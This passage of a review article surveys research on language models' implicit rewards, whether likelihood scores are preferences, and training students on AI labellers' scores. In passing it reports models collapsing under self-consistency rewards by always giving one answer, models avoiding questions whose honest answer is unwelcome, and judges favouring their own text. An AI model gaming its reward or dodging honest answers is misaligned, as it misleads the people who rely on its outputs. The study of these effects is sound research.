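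Garg and colleagues likewise describe small models as highly sensitive to phrasing, but their only controlled test covered one model, Qwen2.5-7B-Instruct, and used prompts from the wrong category. This is a much more drastic change than rewording a prompt, so the 19-point loss is not comparable to the 2-point range of the large PaLM 2 labeller.

Kapikiran and colleagues ran a small comparison on newer models. In one of their methods, a model picks the best of its own four answers, and the probability of its choice serves as its confidence. In a variant, the model can also reply "none of the above", and a low probability for that reply counts as confidence. On MMLU, the variant raised the AUROC by 13 points for Ministral-3-3B and by 7 for GPT-4.1. The gains were almost the same on the medical questions, but on TruthfulQA both models gained about 6 points. This suggests that format matters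 more for the smaller model, though the two models come from different developers and differ in many ways besides size. A proper test would give the same reworded prompts to several sizes of one model family.

### Stability under training

Accuracy before training doesn't determine how long a model can safely learn from its own judgements. In *How Far Can Unsupervised RLVR Scale LLM Training?*, He, Zuo and colleagues (2026) trained 11 models on mathematics problems, rewarding final answers that matched the majority answer among the model's own attempts. This training eventually tends to collapse, because a model can earn the full reward by always giving the same answer, right or wrong.

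Smaller models stayed stable for longer during training. Qwen3-1.7B was still stable well after the point where Qwen3-4B failed, and a 3B model derived from Llama lasted about 40 steps longer than its 8B counterpart. He et al. suggest that larger models have more capacity to fit errors in the reward. However, they trained every model with the same settings, and settings that suit a small model may change a larger one too quickly.

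The effect of earlier training differed between model families. Among the Qwen models of about 1.5 billion parameters, the mathematics model and one fine-tuned on example answers stayed stable, while the base and instruction-tuned models reached the maximum reward by step 180. All the Llama models collapsed, the base model first, at about step 40, and the instruction-tuned model last. Qwen3 models were more stable than Qwen2.5 models.

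Larger models can nevertheless gain more before any collapse. He and colleagues trained two Qwen2.5 mathematics models on 30 competition problems. The 1.5B model ended 11.6 points above its earlier majority-vote score, and the 7B model ended 17.3 points above its own.

*Constitution or Collapse?* (2025) reports that a different method, training Llama 3-8B on its own critiques and revisions, improved harmlessness by 40% but lowered helpfulness by 9% and led to signs of collapse. According to the paper, the collapse occurs because small models write revisions too poor to learn from, and larger models avoid the problem. The two findings are compatible, since a model may need a certain size to produce useful training text and still become unstable when the reward is its own agreement with itself.

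### Models that hide their probabilities

Most of these measurements come from open models, because researchers can read all of their logits. Hu and Frank had to leave out closed models for this reason. A verdict needs only the probabilities of one or two tokens. Some companies provide these, so Kapikiran and colleagues could include GPT-4.1. But OpenAI returned only the most probable tokens, so the researchers had to assign a low value to any reply missing from the list. Computing the log-likelihood of an answer that someone else wrote is harder, because it requires the probabilities of tokens the model might never have chosen.

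The newest closed models in these studies, GPT-4.1 and Claude 4 Sonnet, date from 2025, and only Anthropic's researchers could work with the base version of Claude. None of the studies in this section measures an implicit reward in the leading closed models of late 2026, and none tests one on RewardBench 2. For now, mainly the companies that make those models can find out whether ranking accuracy keeps rising at that level.

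## Whether these scores are preferences

A language model can give an answer a high probability without preferring it, just as a forecaster can predict rain without wanting it. Ranking accuracy doesn't show whether the scores are preferences, because they may match human judgement for reasons unrelated to what the model prefers, if it prefers anything. Better evidence comes from experiments that reword a choice, compare several scores from one model, or track what a model does after it has chosen.

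### What a high score can mean

An answer can score highly for at least four reasons:

| What the score reflects | Example | A way to check |
|---|---|---|
| How common the text is | A stock phrase outranks a fresher one | Count how often people write it |
| How familiar it is to this model | A model ranks its own phrasing above a rival's | Score it with a model trained on other text |
| What the model takes the asker to want | Praise for a poem ranks high when the user wrote it | Say that a stranger wrote it |
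| What the model itself favours | A model picks the dull task less often, whoever asks | The four tests below |

An association can easily be mistaken for a preference. In *Mimicry without understanding* (2026), experimenters told GPT-4o and Qwen2.5-72B-Instruct about two currencies of equal value, the Tenit and the Tanas. One version of the prompt added that people preferred 28 Tanas to 26 Tenits. Anyone would take 28 over 26, so this choice isn't evidence that people like one currency more than the other. The models still tended to favour the currency that people had picked.

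A model's guesses about what someone else wants can also be inconsistent. In *LLM-Derived Preference Judgments Are Not Self-Consistent*, Ford, Bahk and colleagues (2026) asked six models to estimate numerically what a person wants, such as how much the person would pay for a flight, an apartment or a hotel. The estimates were too inconsistent for any single utility function (a rule that gives each option one number for its value) to summarise them faithfully. A score that reflects the model's guess about what the asker wants may therefore be erratic, regardless of what the model itself prefers.

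Four tests help to tell a preference from the alternatives:

1. The ranking survives rewording and reordering. A model that always picks the first option, an extreme form of the position bias found in judges, has shown no preference between the two.
2. The ranking is transitive, so a model that picks A over B and B over C also picks A over C. This tests only pairwise choices, since numerical scores can't run in circles.
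3. Different ways of measuring the preference agree.
4. The ranking predicts what the model does when it has a choice to make.

A bathroom scale can rank people by weight, and its rankings are stable, transitive and consistent with those of other scales, but it has no preferences. These properties alone therefore don't show that a model's scores are preferences, and the test of behaviour matters most.

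### A model trained on insults

Suppose a developer trains a base model on a corpus in which 80% of replies to requests for help are insults. When asked "Could you help me move this sofa?", the model gives insulting replies a total probability of 0.8. The corpus alone explains this probability, but under Li and colleagues' assumption that writers are near-optimal experts, it would mean that an insult is the better reply.

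Now suppose the corpus also contains letters to grandparents, of which 1% are insulting. If the model gives insults a probability of 0.01 in such letters, it matches the corpus in both settings, and we don't need a preference to explain its scores. A probability of 0.2 might reflect a preference, but it could also come from poor learning, with the model using common phrases in places where people rarely use them.

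A model might rank answers one way by their likelihood and the opposite way when asked whether each one is good. People who trade insults also complain about receiving them, so the model could assign a high probability to an insulting reply and also to "No" when asked whether that reply was good. It isn't obvious that either probability reflects the model's real preference.

Behaviour would be more persuasive evidence of a preference. The developer could let the model choose between joining a hostile conversation and a friendly one, vary the order and descriptions of the options, and require an extra step to join the hostile one. If the model kept taking that step, even in settings where the corpus's writers would not, prediction would no longer be the obvious explanation. If it didn't, that would be weaker evidence against a preference, because a base model may not understand that it has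 a choice.

In *How Does Post-Training Shape LLM Value Preferences?*, Liu, Xu and colleagues (2026) ran a real experiment similar to this one, with opinions instead of insults. They took survey questions on which two groups, such as Democrats and Republicans, give different majority answers, and fine-tuned three base models on eleven mixtures of those answers, from 0% to 100% for one group. On reworded versions of the training questions, the models leaned further than their training data did. When 70% of the training answers came from one group, for example, the model sided with that group more than 70% of the time. The models also leaned, though less strongly, on questions that the training had not covered.

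Frequency in the training text can therefore make a model side with one group even on new questions, which goes beyond copying. But this tendency depended on the mixture of training text. After training on an even mixture, most of the models sided with the two groups about equally often.

### Utilities fitted to forced choices

The best-known evidence that models have preferences comes from *Utility Engineering*, by Mazeika, Yin and colleagues (2025). They wrote 500 short descriptions of outcomes, such as "You receive a kayak" and "Global poverty rates decline by 10%". They showed 23 models two outcomes at a time, asked which state of the world the model would prefer, and allowed only "A" or "B" as a reply. They usually asked each question ten times, and they swapped the order of the options.

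To turn the choices into utilities, they used a Thurstonian model, a relative of the Bradley–Terry formula in which each outcome's utility varies around a mean μ with variance σ²:

P(x preferred to y) = Φ((μ(x) − μ(y)) / √(σ²(x) + σ²(y)))

Φ is the cumulative normal distribution. If x's mean is higher by 1 and each variance is 0.5, the model picks x 84% of the time. If each variance is 2, that falls to 69%.

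The utilities fit the models' choices better as models became more capable. The chance that a model's preferences among three randomly chosen outcomes formed a cycle dropped below 1% in the largest models, whereas random choices would give 25%. Mazeika and colleagues also asked open-ended questions, such as which painting the model would save from a museum fire. The largest models named their highest-utility option more than 60% of the time.

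For both GPT-4o and GPT-4o-mini, the measured utilities correlated strongly across seven languages. The correlations were also strong when the questions had typing errors, different phrasings or different option labels, or came after long stretches of software code. This is good evidence that the utilities are stable, though only for two models from one company.

Order still mattered for close choices. When GPT-4o chose between $3,000 and a car, it picked whichever option came first, but it consistently took the money at $10,000 and the car at $1,000. Mazeika and colleagues interpret "always pick A" as a way of expressing indifference, and they show that averaging over both orders makes the utilities fit better. A bias toward the first option that decides close choices would produce the same pattern and the same improvement in fit.

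The fitted utilities also imply exchange rates between lives in different countries. GPT-4o's choices, for example, imply that about ten lives in the United States are worth one in Japan. These rates come from a curve for each country, U(N) = a ln N + b, where N is the number of lives. On such curves, a small gap in utility becomes a large ratio of lives. If a is 0.5 for both countries, a gap of 1.15 produces a ratio of ten. The evidence therefore supports the order of the countries better than it supports the rates.

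The study provides only limited evidence about implicit rewards. The models it lists are chat models, which their developers had already trained to answer as an assistant should. A forced choice is also a kind of verdict, so the results don't show that an answer's log-likelihood measures a preference. Mazeika and colleagues suspect that pretraining text explains why larger models have similar utilities, but they did not test this on base models.

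### Better outcomes that win less often

Ajayi, Chowdhury and Lazar (2026), in *Incoherent Values?*, object that fitting a utility function to a fixed set of choices is too easy a test, and that a real preference should also predict choices about new, related outcomes. They took statements from Mazeika and colleagues' list and wrote three weaker and three stronger versions of each, making a seven-step ladder. After screening, they kept 100 ladders and compared every step with 30 other statements, 20 times each. If a model prefers an outcome to some alternative, it should also prefer an improved version of that outcome to the same alternative, so the share of wins should never fall on the way up the ladder.

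Across 16 model configurations, it never fell in 59.5% of cases on average. Yet the models chose the better of two steps from the same ladder 97.3% of the time, so they could tell which step was better. Coherence did not rise steadily with size either:

| Model | Never falls, reasoning off (%) | Never falls, reasoning on (%) |
|---|---|---|
| GPT-5.4 Nano | 25.3 | 58.2 |
| GPT-5.4 Mini | 54.1 | 74.3 |
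| GPT-5.4 | 41.3 | 58.6 |

A single small dip fails a whole ladder in this test, but a model that gives the same choice at every step passes. Claude Opus 4.6 with reasoning had the highest pass rate, 80.1%, but also the smallest share of comparisons with a statistically reliable trend, 58.0%, so some of its passes probably come from ladders where its choice didn't change.

The opposite happened with the one base model, GLM-4.5, which Ajayi and colleagues scored by log-probability. Only 10.1% of its curves never fell, but 87.4% had a reliable trend. Probabilities rarely tie exactly, so few of a base model's curves pass by being flat. Seven different numbers in random order form a rising sequence only once in 5,040 times, so 10.1% is far better than chance. The base model's probabilities do depend on how good an outcome is, but too unevenly to rank outcomes reliably.

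Survey questions give even less support for treating these scores as preferences. *Randomness, Not Representation* (Khan, Casper and Hadfield-Menell, 2025) tested the common practice of using such questions to place a model among human cultures, and found that the results changed with the format of the question. This is compatible with GPT-4o's stable utilities, because a model may rank less poverty above a kayak in any wording, while its answer to a closely balanced question about values depends on the layout.

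### Values inherited from the base model

The strongest evidence that log-likelihoods themselves contain something like values comes from reward models, which developers build from language models. *Reward Models Inherit Value Biases from Pretraining* (Christian, Thompson and colleagues, 2026) examines how much of the original language model remains in the reward model. It tests ten leading reward models built on either Google's Gemma or Meta's Llama. Each reward model scored every token in its vocabulary as the answer to 54 prompts, such as "What, in one word, is the greatest thing ever?"

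Psychologists group words about individual achievement ("success", "skills") under agency and words about relationships ("love", "friends") under communion. The Llama-based reward models ranked agency words higher than the Gemma-based ones did, and communion words lower. When the prompts asked for the worst thing ever, the pattern reversed. Word frequency alone can't explain the reversal, because a common word would rank higher for both questions. But one model's training text may have called love the greatest thing more often.

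The researchers then looked at the log-probabilities of Gemma 2 2B and Llama 3.2 3B. They found the same split in the instruction-tuned versions and in the base models. To compare the two families directly, they turned to the log-ratio, with Gemma as the reference, but extremely rare tokens dominated it. If one model gives a junk token a probability of one in a trillion and the other one in a billion, the log-ratio is 6.9, although neither would ever produce it. They therefore multiplied the log-ratio by the token's average probability under the two models:

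score = ½ (p + q) × (log q − log p)

The junk token now scores almost zero, while a token that rises from 0.1 to 0.5 scores about 0.48. For the greatest-thing prompt, "Freedom" ranked first out of more than 85,000 tokens, and "Love" ranked second to last, just above a formatting mark. "Freedom" outscored "Love" in all 21 pairings of Llama and Gemma models, and the gap mostly grew with model size.

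Preference training reduced the difference slowly. Christian and colleagues trained two reward models on the same 77,000 preference pairs, one starting from Llama and one from Gemma. The gap narrowed early, then stopped shrinking about a third of the way through training. With a different dataset, it took about 100,000 pairs to offset most of the gap. Another group's reward models, trained on more than 630,000 pairs, still differed strikingly, but that group's method is designed to preserve the original model's ability to write and may preserve its leanings too.

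This is a practical warning for anyone who wants to replace human labels with a base model's scores, because choosing a model also means choosing values. It is weaker evidence of preference. The leaning reappears in another scorer and resists retraining, as a preference might, but a habit of prediction learned from a very large amount of text would do the same. The main tests also used one-word answers.

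### Familiar text and a model's own text

Familiarity affects a model's judgments of text as well as the likelihoods it assigns. Researchers usually measure familiarity by perplexity, which is the exponential of minus the average log-likelihood per token. An average of −1.1 gives a perplexity of about 3, and lower values mean more predictable text. In *Self-Preference Bias in LLM-as-a-Judge* (2024), nearly all the models tested rated text with lower perplexity more highly, whether or not they had written it. A model's own text tends to have low perplexity, so its apparent preference for its own answers could be a preference for familiar wording.

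*Self-Preference Bias in Rubric-Based Evaluation of Large Language Models* (2026) later found that familiarity doesn't fully explain why judges favour their own answers. It sorted answers into four groups by perplexity and compared how judges treated their own answers and other models' answers within each group, using a ratio where 1 means no self-preference. Among the most familiar (lowest-perplexity) answers, the ratio was 1.48 for programming problems but only 1.03 for health questions. It reached 1.88 for programs that a judge recognised as its own.

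*Fairness or Fluency?* (2026) paired answers in different languages and found correlations of only about −0.3 to −0.4 between a judge's preference and the difference in log perplexity. These account for 9% to 16% of the variation. Even at equal perplexity differences, the judge favoured English answers over Chinese ones.

Together, these results make the agreement test harder to use. If a model's verdict and its log-likelihood both favour an answer, familiar wording may be the reason for both, so they don't count as two independent signs of a preference.

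### Two rewards in one model

A model's written ratings often disagree with the reward implied by its likelihoods. In *Self-Consistency of the Internal Reward Models Improves Self-Rewarding Language Models*, Zhou, Guo and colleagues (2025) repeated Yuan and colleagues' procedure with Mistral-7B, which rated its own answers and then learned from the ratings through three rounds of DPO. After each round, the model's written ratings and the log-ratio reward that DPO creates disagreed about which answer was better in 48% to 52% of pairs, about the rate expected by chance.

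Inaccurate scores could explain this disagreement even if the model has one underlying preference. On the RewardBench pairs for which the judge gave a usable ranking, its accuracy was only about 50%. A judge that guesses will disagree with any independent score half the time. Even if two scores are each right on 60% of pairs and their errors are independent, they agree on only 52% of pairs. When they do agree, they are right 69% of the time. Zhou, Guo and colleagues also found higher accuracy on pairs where the two rewards agreed than either reward achieved alone.

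They also point out that the log-ratio mostly reproduces the model's training labels, which an earlier version of the model supplied. On the training pairs, then, the disagreement is largely between the model's current judgement and its earlier one. People change their minds too, but a person who reversed half their rankings after each round of practice would not seem to have had firm preferences.

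To reduce this disagreement, the researchers penalize it during training and run DPO only on pairs where the two rewards agree. The model's length-corrected win rate on AlpacaEval 2.0 rose from 10.8% to 24.9%, while ordinary self-rewarding left it almost unchanged. The two rewards also came to agree on most pairs. The method is useful, but it means that training can make the scores agree, so afterward we can't tell from their agreement whether the model had a preference before the training.

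### What models say and what they choose

Economists distinguish stated preferences, which people report, from revealed preferences, which their choices show. *Alignment Revisited* (2025) applies the distinction to language models by comparing the general principles a model endorses with its decisions in concrete scenarios.

The values a model says it prefers can differ greatly from those its choices imply. *Will AI Tell Lies to Save Sick Children?* (2025) ranked values such as truthfulness in two ways, by asking models to choose between them and by looking at the actions the models picked in risky dilemmas. The correlation between the two rankings was −0.115 for GPT-4o and −0.318 for Claude 3.7 Sonnet, where 1 would be perfect agreement. The models' actions were more consistent than their stated values. On a scale where 1 is complete consistency, Claude scored 0.762 for its actions across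 contexts and 0.550 for its stated values across prompts.

Part of this gap comes from how researchers ask. *Mind the Gap* (2026) let models give neutral replies. Allowing these only for stated values filtered out weak opinions, and the rankings then matched the models' forced choices in scenarios much better. When models could also stay neutral in the scenarios, many replied "Depends" so consistently that the correlation fell to around zero or below. Forcing a choice can therefore produce a ranking that a model would not otherwise have given.

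A scenario only describes a choice. In *AI Revealed Preferences*, Wang, Lobanova and colleagues (2026) made 20 models carry out the tasks they chose. In one experiment, models chose whether to do a task for a given number of items or for twice as many. They picked the shorter version more often for tedious tasks, such as converting temperatures or sorting words, than for creative tasks with the same output length, such as writing metaphors. More capable models showed a larger difference.

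In another experiment, models chose which of two questions to answer. They avoided questions whose honest answer the asker would probably not welcome. The effect was 310 Elo points, which means choosing such a question over an otherwise similar one about 14% of the time. Training for helpfulness and honesty would not obviously produce this aversion.

Models also strongly favoured what the researchers call "leisure" questions, which are designed to elicit the kind of text that models write when they can write anything. But a language model wrote the leisure questions and people wrote the rest, so the result might be partly due to models favouring familiar text.

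Cycles were rarer in more capable models, as in *Utility Engineering*. The correlation between capability and cycle frequency was −0.67 for the questions, and −0.60 after the researchers excluded six models with strong position bias. For a set of professional tasks, the correlation after the same exclusion was −0.25, which is not statistically significant. The study included no base models, so its results can't show which of these dispositions existed before the models became assistants.

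### When a preferred outcome is the prize

A model with preferences might also work harder for the outcomes it prefers. Zhou and Ackerman (2026), in *When Preferences Fail to Become Incentives*, tested this with seven instruction-tuned models. They first fitted utilities to the models' choices about lives saved and government policies, and these utilities predicted 94.4% of held-out choices. Each model then wrote essays, grant abstracts, incident reports and translations for an imaginary competition in which a sponsor would fund a certain outcome if the model won. Other models judged the writing without seeing which outcome was at stake.

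| Difference between the two prompts | Share won by the first version (%) |
|---|---|
| A highly ranked prize against a low-ranked one | 51.2 |
| A plea for effort against none | 76.8 |
| "World-class" writer against "skilled" writer | 61.2 |
| A harmful prize against no stated prize | 40.5 |

The models wrote better when urged to and worse for harmful causes, so the prompts did affect them, but their own rankings made no reliable difference. If this were because the models had no reason to believe in the sponsor, the harmful prize should have had no effect either. But developers train models specifically against harmful requests, so the harmful prize's effect may reflect a trained reaction to certain words.

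Persistence may be a more sensitive measure than quality. *Value Leakage* (2026) told models to send money to various recipients with a tool that always returned an error, and counted the attempts before each model gave up. It also asked the models how much they liked a donation to each recipient. The correlation between liking and attempts was 0.62 for Claude Opus 4.8, 0.50 for GPT-5.5 and 0.42 for Gemini 3.1 Pro.

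Results from games are less encouraging. *Jointly Modeling Preferences and Imperfect Decision-Making in Large Language Models* (2026) reports that preferences estimated from standard questionnaire-style tasks do not carry over directly to strategic interactions. A ranking can evidently guide one kind of behaviour but not another, so developers have to measure the particular behaviour they care about.

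### Predicting a character or having a preference

The deflationary view is that none of this shows that a model prefers anything. A base model only predicts text, so it can continue a letter from a saint or a bully, and any preferences belong to the character writing the letter. Ajayi and colleagues describe a version in which a language model has no values at its core, only a vast number of possible characters. The insult-trained model fits this view well, since it continues a hostile prompt with hostility but is kind when continuing a letter to a grandparent.

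The functional view requires less for something to count as a preference. Wang, Lobanova and colleagues use "preference" for a stable disposition to choose one thing over another and take no position on whether models feel anything. By this definition, a stable ranking that guides behaviour is a preference even if next-token prediction produces it. Objecting that the model is "only predicting" is then like objecting that a person is only firing neurons. But a defender of this view still has to show that the model has a stable ranking.

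Gilg, Beckmann and colleagues (2026), in *Probing Persona-Dependent Preferences in Language Models*, looked for a representation of value inside two instruction-tuned models, Gemma-3-27B and Qwen-3.5-122B. They fitted utilities to the models' choices between tasks, then searched the activations for a direction that predicted those utilities. To count as a representation of value, the direction had to predict preferences on new tasks, change when the model's preferences changed, and alter choices when the researchers manipulated it. On new tasks, its predictions correlated with the utilities at 0.87 for Gemma and 0.94 for Qwen. When the researchers pushed Gemma's activations along the direction for one task and against it for the other, the chance of choosing the first task moved from about 1% to about 99%.

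Gilg and colleagues then told Gemma to play an evil character. The direction had given harmless tasks higher values than harmful ones, but under the evil character this order reversed. A separate text-encoding model, trained to predict the same utilities from the conversation alone, showed no such reversal. Gemma seems to use the same internal mechanism to represent what is good for whichever character it is playing, and the researchers found no clear sign of another set of preferences beneath the character's.

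This result partly supports both views. An instruction-tuned model has something that works like a preference, and it belongs to the assistant character that training makes the default. A base model has no default character, and its log-likelihoods change with the character the prompt suggests. None of these studies provides evidence that some ranking persists across characters and affects what the base model does, which we would need before calling those log-likelihoods the model's preferences.

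## Using one model's scores to train another

A developer who wants cheap labels can use one model (the labeller) to score answers for another (the student), as long as the scores make the student better, whether or not the labeller actually prefers anything. The developer can turn the scores into preference pairs, with the higher-scoring answer as the chosen one, or into probabilities that also record how clear each choice was. The student can then be trained on these labels directly with DPO, or the developer can fit a reward model to them first. The labeller can also score each answer while the student trains, so that no labels need to be stored.

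### Hard and soft labels

A hard label records only which answer won. A soft label estimates the probability that a judge would prefer it. *Geometric-Averaged Preference Optimization for Soft Preference Labels* (2024) gives the example of a 70% chance, which can come from a vote among several people or from an AI labeller's scores. If p is the soft label for answer A and "gap" is A's reward minus B's, the loss for a reward model is

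loss = −p × log σ(gap) − (1 − p) × log(1 − σ(gap))

This loss is lowest when the gap equals log(p / (1 − p)). A hard label sets p to 1, so the loss keeps falling no matter how large the gap gets. The table compares the two kinds of label for three pairs. The "push" is the strength of the first training step when both answers start with equal scores.

| Labeller's probability for A | Best gap, soft label | Push, soft label | Push, hard label |
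|---|---|---|---|
| 0.55 | 0.20 | 0.05 | 0.50 |
| 0.75 | 1.10 | 0.25 | 0.50 |
| 0.95 | 2.94 | 0.45 | 0.50 |

With hard labels, a near-tie counts as much as an obvious case, which can turn a slight bias into a strong one. Suppose a labeller compares ten pairs of answers, each with one long and one short. In nine pairs it gives the long answer a probability of 0.55, and in the tenth it gives 0.02 because the long answer contains a dangerous error. With hard labels, the long answer wins 90% of the time. The soft labels average 0.497, so a reward model that used only length would learn almost no preference from them. This advantage of soft labels depends on calibration, because an overconfident labeller's probabilities are close to 0 or 1 even for near-ties.

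### Constitutional AI

Anthropic's *Constitutional AI* (2022) used soft labels to train a harmless assistant without human labels of harm. First, a chatbot trained only to be helpful answered prompts designed to draw out harmful answers. It then criticised each answer against a written principle and revised it. Fine-tuning a base model on the revisions, along with ordinary helpful answers, produced the first version of the assistant.

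This assistant then wrote two answers to each harmful prompt. A base model received the conversation, a principle for choosing the less harmful answer, and the two answers as options (A) and (B). The researchers normalised its probabilities for the two options and used them as soft labels to train a reward model. They drew one of 16 principles at random for each pair, which made the reward model more robust than a single principle did. The reward model was trained on 182,831 of these comparisons and 135,296 human comparisons of helpfulness. The researchers then used it to train the assistant with reinforcement learning.

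Soft labels worked much better than hard ones, which the researchers attribute to the base model's good calibration. When they had a chatbot reason in writing before choosing, it usually settled on one option, so the probabilities came out close to 0 or 1. Limiting the probabilities to between 0.4 and 0.6 gave the best results. A probability of 0.97 then becomes 0.6, and the difference in reward scores that best fits the label shrinks from about 3.5 to 0.4. The limited label records little more than which answer was preferred, but it stops the reward model from scoring the two answers too far apart.

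Crowdworkers judged the assistant less harmful than one trained on human labels of harm. However, the researchers had told these crowdworkers to prefer answers that explained a refusal over evasive ones, whereas the older human labels had probably rewarded evasion. The result therefore partly reflects the change in instructions. It also shows a practical advantage of the method, since rewriting a principle costs much less than collecting tens of thousands of new labels.

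### Labellers the size of the student

Lee and colleagues compared AI labels with human labels more directly. They fitted one reward model to soft labels from the largest PaLM 2 model and another to human labels, then used each to train the smallest PaLM 2 model. Human evaluators compared the results. The table gives the share of comparisons, in per cent, that the first model in each row won:

| Comparison | Summaries | Helpful dialogue |
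|---|---|---|
| Large labeller against starting model | 71 | 63 |
| Human labels against starting model | 73 | 64 |
| Large labeller against human labels | 50 | 52 |
| Same-size labeller against starting model | 68 | not tested |
| Direct score against starting model | 74 | 66 |

AI and human labels were about equally useful on both tasks. On a third task, about harmful requests, evaluators rated 88% of the model's answers harmless when it was trained on AI labels, 76% when it was trained on human labels and 64% when it was trained on neither. Lee and colleagues estimate that AI labelling cost less than a tenth as much as human labelling.

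The same-size result is surprising because the smallest labeller agreed with people far less often than the largest did, yet their students' win rates, 68% and 71%, were not statistically significantly different. One likely reason is that a reward model fitted to many labels averages out some of their random errors. Label accuracy still matters, since in a separate experiment with two students, the one whose labels agreed better with people's won significantly more often.

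For the direct score, the labeller rates each answer from 1 to 10 while the student trains. The reward is the average of the possible ratings, weighted by the probability the labeller gives each one. Training on this score beat training on a reward model built from the same-size labeller in 60% of head-to-head comparisons. Lee and colleagues suggest that fitting a reward model loses information, and that the reward model becomes less reliable as the student's answers move away from those it was trained on. But the gain may also come from having the labeller rate one answer instead of choosing between two, since small models often judge single answers better.

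In helpful dialogue, the labeller and the student were the same model before training. After training, the student had a 66% win rate with human evaluators, which shows that a model can improve in their judgment by training on its own labels.

### Reusing the log-ratio

After DPO, a developer can score any new answer with the log-ratio between the trained model and its reference. *Bootstrapping Language Models with DPO Implicit Rewards* (Chen, Liu and colleagues, 2024) uses this score for further rounds of training. In its method, DICE, the current model writes 16 answers to each prompt. The answers with the highest and lowest log-ratios become the chosen and rejected answers in a pair, and the model trains on these pairs with DPO. In the next round, the log-ratio compares the updated model with its predecessor.

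When Chen and colleagues used the log-ratio alone to pick answers, the chosen answers were on average 1,031 characters longer than the rejected ones. They therefore subtracted a penalty for each character and searched for the penalty size that brought the average difference closest to zero. This left the chosen answers 21 characters shorter on average. They also mixed in pairs from the original preference data, a technique called replay, to stop the model from forgetting its earlier training.

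They started with two models that had already learned from UltraFeedback. After two further rounds, the length-corrected win rates on AlpacaEval 2.0, in per cent, were:

| Further training | Zephyr-7B | Llama-3-8B |
|---|---|---|
| None | 12.7 | 18.2 |
| DPO on the original pairs | 5.0 | 21.0 |
| New answers, labelled by the model's written ratings | 14.1 | 21.8 |
| DICE | 20.7 | 27.6 |

Much of the gain depended on the length penalty. After one round on Zephyr without replay, the win rate was 13.3% with no penalty, 18.9% with the chosen penalty and 14.4% with double that penalty. Adding replay while keeping the chosen penalty raised the first-round win rate only to 19.0%, although a half-and-half mixture did best over two rounds. Chen and colleagues saw no further improvement after three rounds.

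In the DICE experiments, the log-ratio also agreed with GPT-4o about the model's own answers more often than explicit reward models did. On 500 pairs, it agreed 69.8% of the time, compared with 62.4% for a reward model trained on the same preference data and 65.6% for one trained on 555,000 pairs. The test favours the log-ratio, so this result may not contradict the earlier finding that log-ratio rewards generalise less well. The pairs came from DICE's own training data, where each pair consists of the answers that the length-corrected log-ratio ranked highest and lowest out of 16. The log-ratio therefore gave the two answers in each pair widely different scores, while the other models may have scored some pairs much more closely.

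### Spreading a few labels

In *Spread Preference Annotation*, Kim, Lee and colleagues (2024) use a similar procedure to extend a small set of labels. They trained a Mistral-7B model with DPO on 2,000 UltraFeedback pairs, 3.3% of the dataset. Over three rounds, the model then wrote two answers to each of about 58,000 new prompts, and the answer with the higher log-ratio was labelled as better.

Some of these labels are bound to be wrong, so the researchers soften the least certain 10% from 1 to 0.9. To find them, they estimate what a more strongly trained version of the model would predict:

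exaggerated logits = (1 + λ) × current logits − λ × reference logits

Softening the labels this way raised the final length-corrected win rate on AlpacaEval 2.0 from 14.4% to 15.4%. The model had scored 7.6% before any preference training and 9.0% after learning from the 2,000 pairs. Zephyr, which started from the same base model and learned from all of UltraFeedback, scored 11.8%. This comparison doesn't show that 2,000 labels are more useful than 60,000, because Zephyr's preference training used a fixed set of answers, while Kim and colleagues' model kept learning from new answers it generated.

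A better-controlled test began with the model from the first round, which had a win rate of 10.6%, and changed only the score that labelled the second round:

| Score used for labelling | Win rate afterwards (%) |
|---|---|
| Log-ratio against the model before preference training | 15.1 |
| Log-ratio against the previous round's model | 13.7 |
| PairRM, an external reward model | 13.6 |
| Log-likelihood | 12.8 |

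Log-likelihood did worst, as expected if subtracting a reference helps, but the model trained on its labels still improved. Without a run on random labels, it is hard to tell how much of that improvement came from the labels.

Both DICE and Spread Preference Annotation depend on earlier supervision from UltraFeedback, where GPT-4 judged the answers, although their papers describe it as human preference data. The methods therefore mostly extend a stronger model's judgements. Kim and colleagues also tried starting without any labelled pairs, using the log-ratio between Mistral's instruction-tuned and base versions, but the win rate rose only from 10.1% to 11.6%.

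### Weak labellers and strong students

Researchers at OpenAI showed in 2023 that a strong model trained on a weaker model's labels can outperform its teacher, an effect they called weak-to-strong generalization. Tao and Li (2024), in *Your Weak LLM is Secretly a Strong Teacher for Alignment*, apply the idea to chatbots. They trained OPT-125M, which has 125 million parameters, on part of Anthropic's HH-RLHF preference data, then used its log-ratio to label the rest. The students trained on these labels had between 1.3 and 13 billion parameters.

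The labeller agreed with the human labels on 60.6% of pairs, but a separate reward model scored students trained on its labels about the same as or higher than students trained on the human labels. GPT-4 also judged the two groups about equal on 100 prompts. Using a larger labeller made little difference, and OPT-125M was a slightly better labeller than GPT-4, which was given only a prompt.

Tao and Li attribute this partly to the quality of the human labels. In 44.3% of the pairs where OPT-125M disagreed with people, the separate reward model preferred the same answer as OPT-125M. These pairs also tended to be harder to judge. When they asked GPT-4 the same question ten times, it gave its majority answer 84% of the time on pairs where OPT-125M and people agreed, but 66% of the time where they disagreed.

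Another of their experiments suggests that the labels mattered less than the results imply. They trained OPT-1.3B on different subsets of the weak labels:

| Labels used | Agreement with people (%) | Student's reward score | Gain over the untrained student |
|---|---|---|---|
| All | 60.6 | 4.84 | 2.61 |
| Only those that match the human labels | 100 | 4.78 | 2.56 |
| Only those that contradict the human labels | 0 | 4.01 | 1.79 |

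Labels that always contradicted people's preferences produced more than two thirds of the full gain. On those pairs, the reward model also scored the "chosen" answers slightly lower on average than the rejected ones (5.17 against 5.53), so the quality of the labels can hardly explain the improvement. A simpler explanation is that every student model first learned to imitate the chosen answers. OPT-1.3B had no previous training as a chatbot, so imitating almost any reasonable answer would have helped.

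*When Weak LLMs Speak with Confidence, Preference Alignment Gets Stronger* (2026) builds on this work by studying how to make better use of a weak labeller. *Weak-to-Strong Generalization under Distribution Shifts* (2025) describes an older approach in which several weak models label answers by their log-probabilities, without any preference training. That paper first trains its own weak models on preference data, so that their scores carry more information about preferences.

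A student can also learn from the size of the log-ratio, with no preference pairs at all. Zhu, He and colleagues (2024), in *Weak-to-Strong Preference Optimization*, train a small model with DPO and measure how much each answer's log-likelihood changes. They then train the student to change by a proportional amount:

loss = (γ × student's log-ratio − labeller's log-ratio)² / number of tokens

If DPO raised the labeller's log-likelihood for an answer by 2 and γ is 0.5, the student's should rise by 4. Any γ below 1 makes the student change more than the labeller did. The method produced these win rates on Arena-Hard, a set of difficult user questions:

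| Model | Before (%) | After DPO (%) | After learning from the small model (%) |
|---|---|---|---|
| Qwen2-1.5B-Instruct, the labeller | 2.4 | 4.0 | |
| Qwen2-7B-Instruct, the student | 39.7 | 39.3 | 49.6 |

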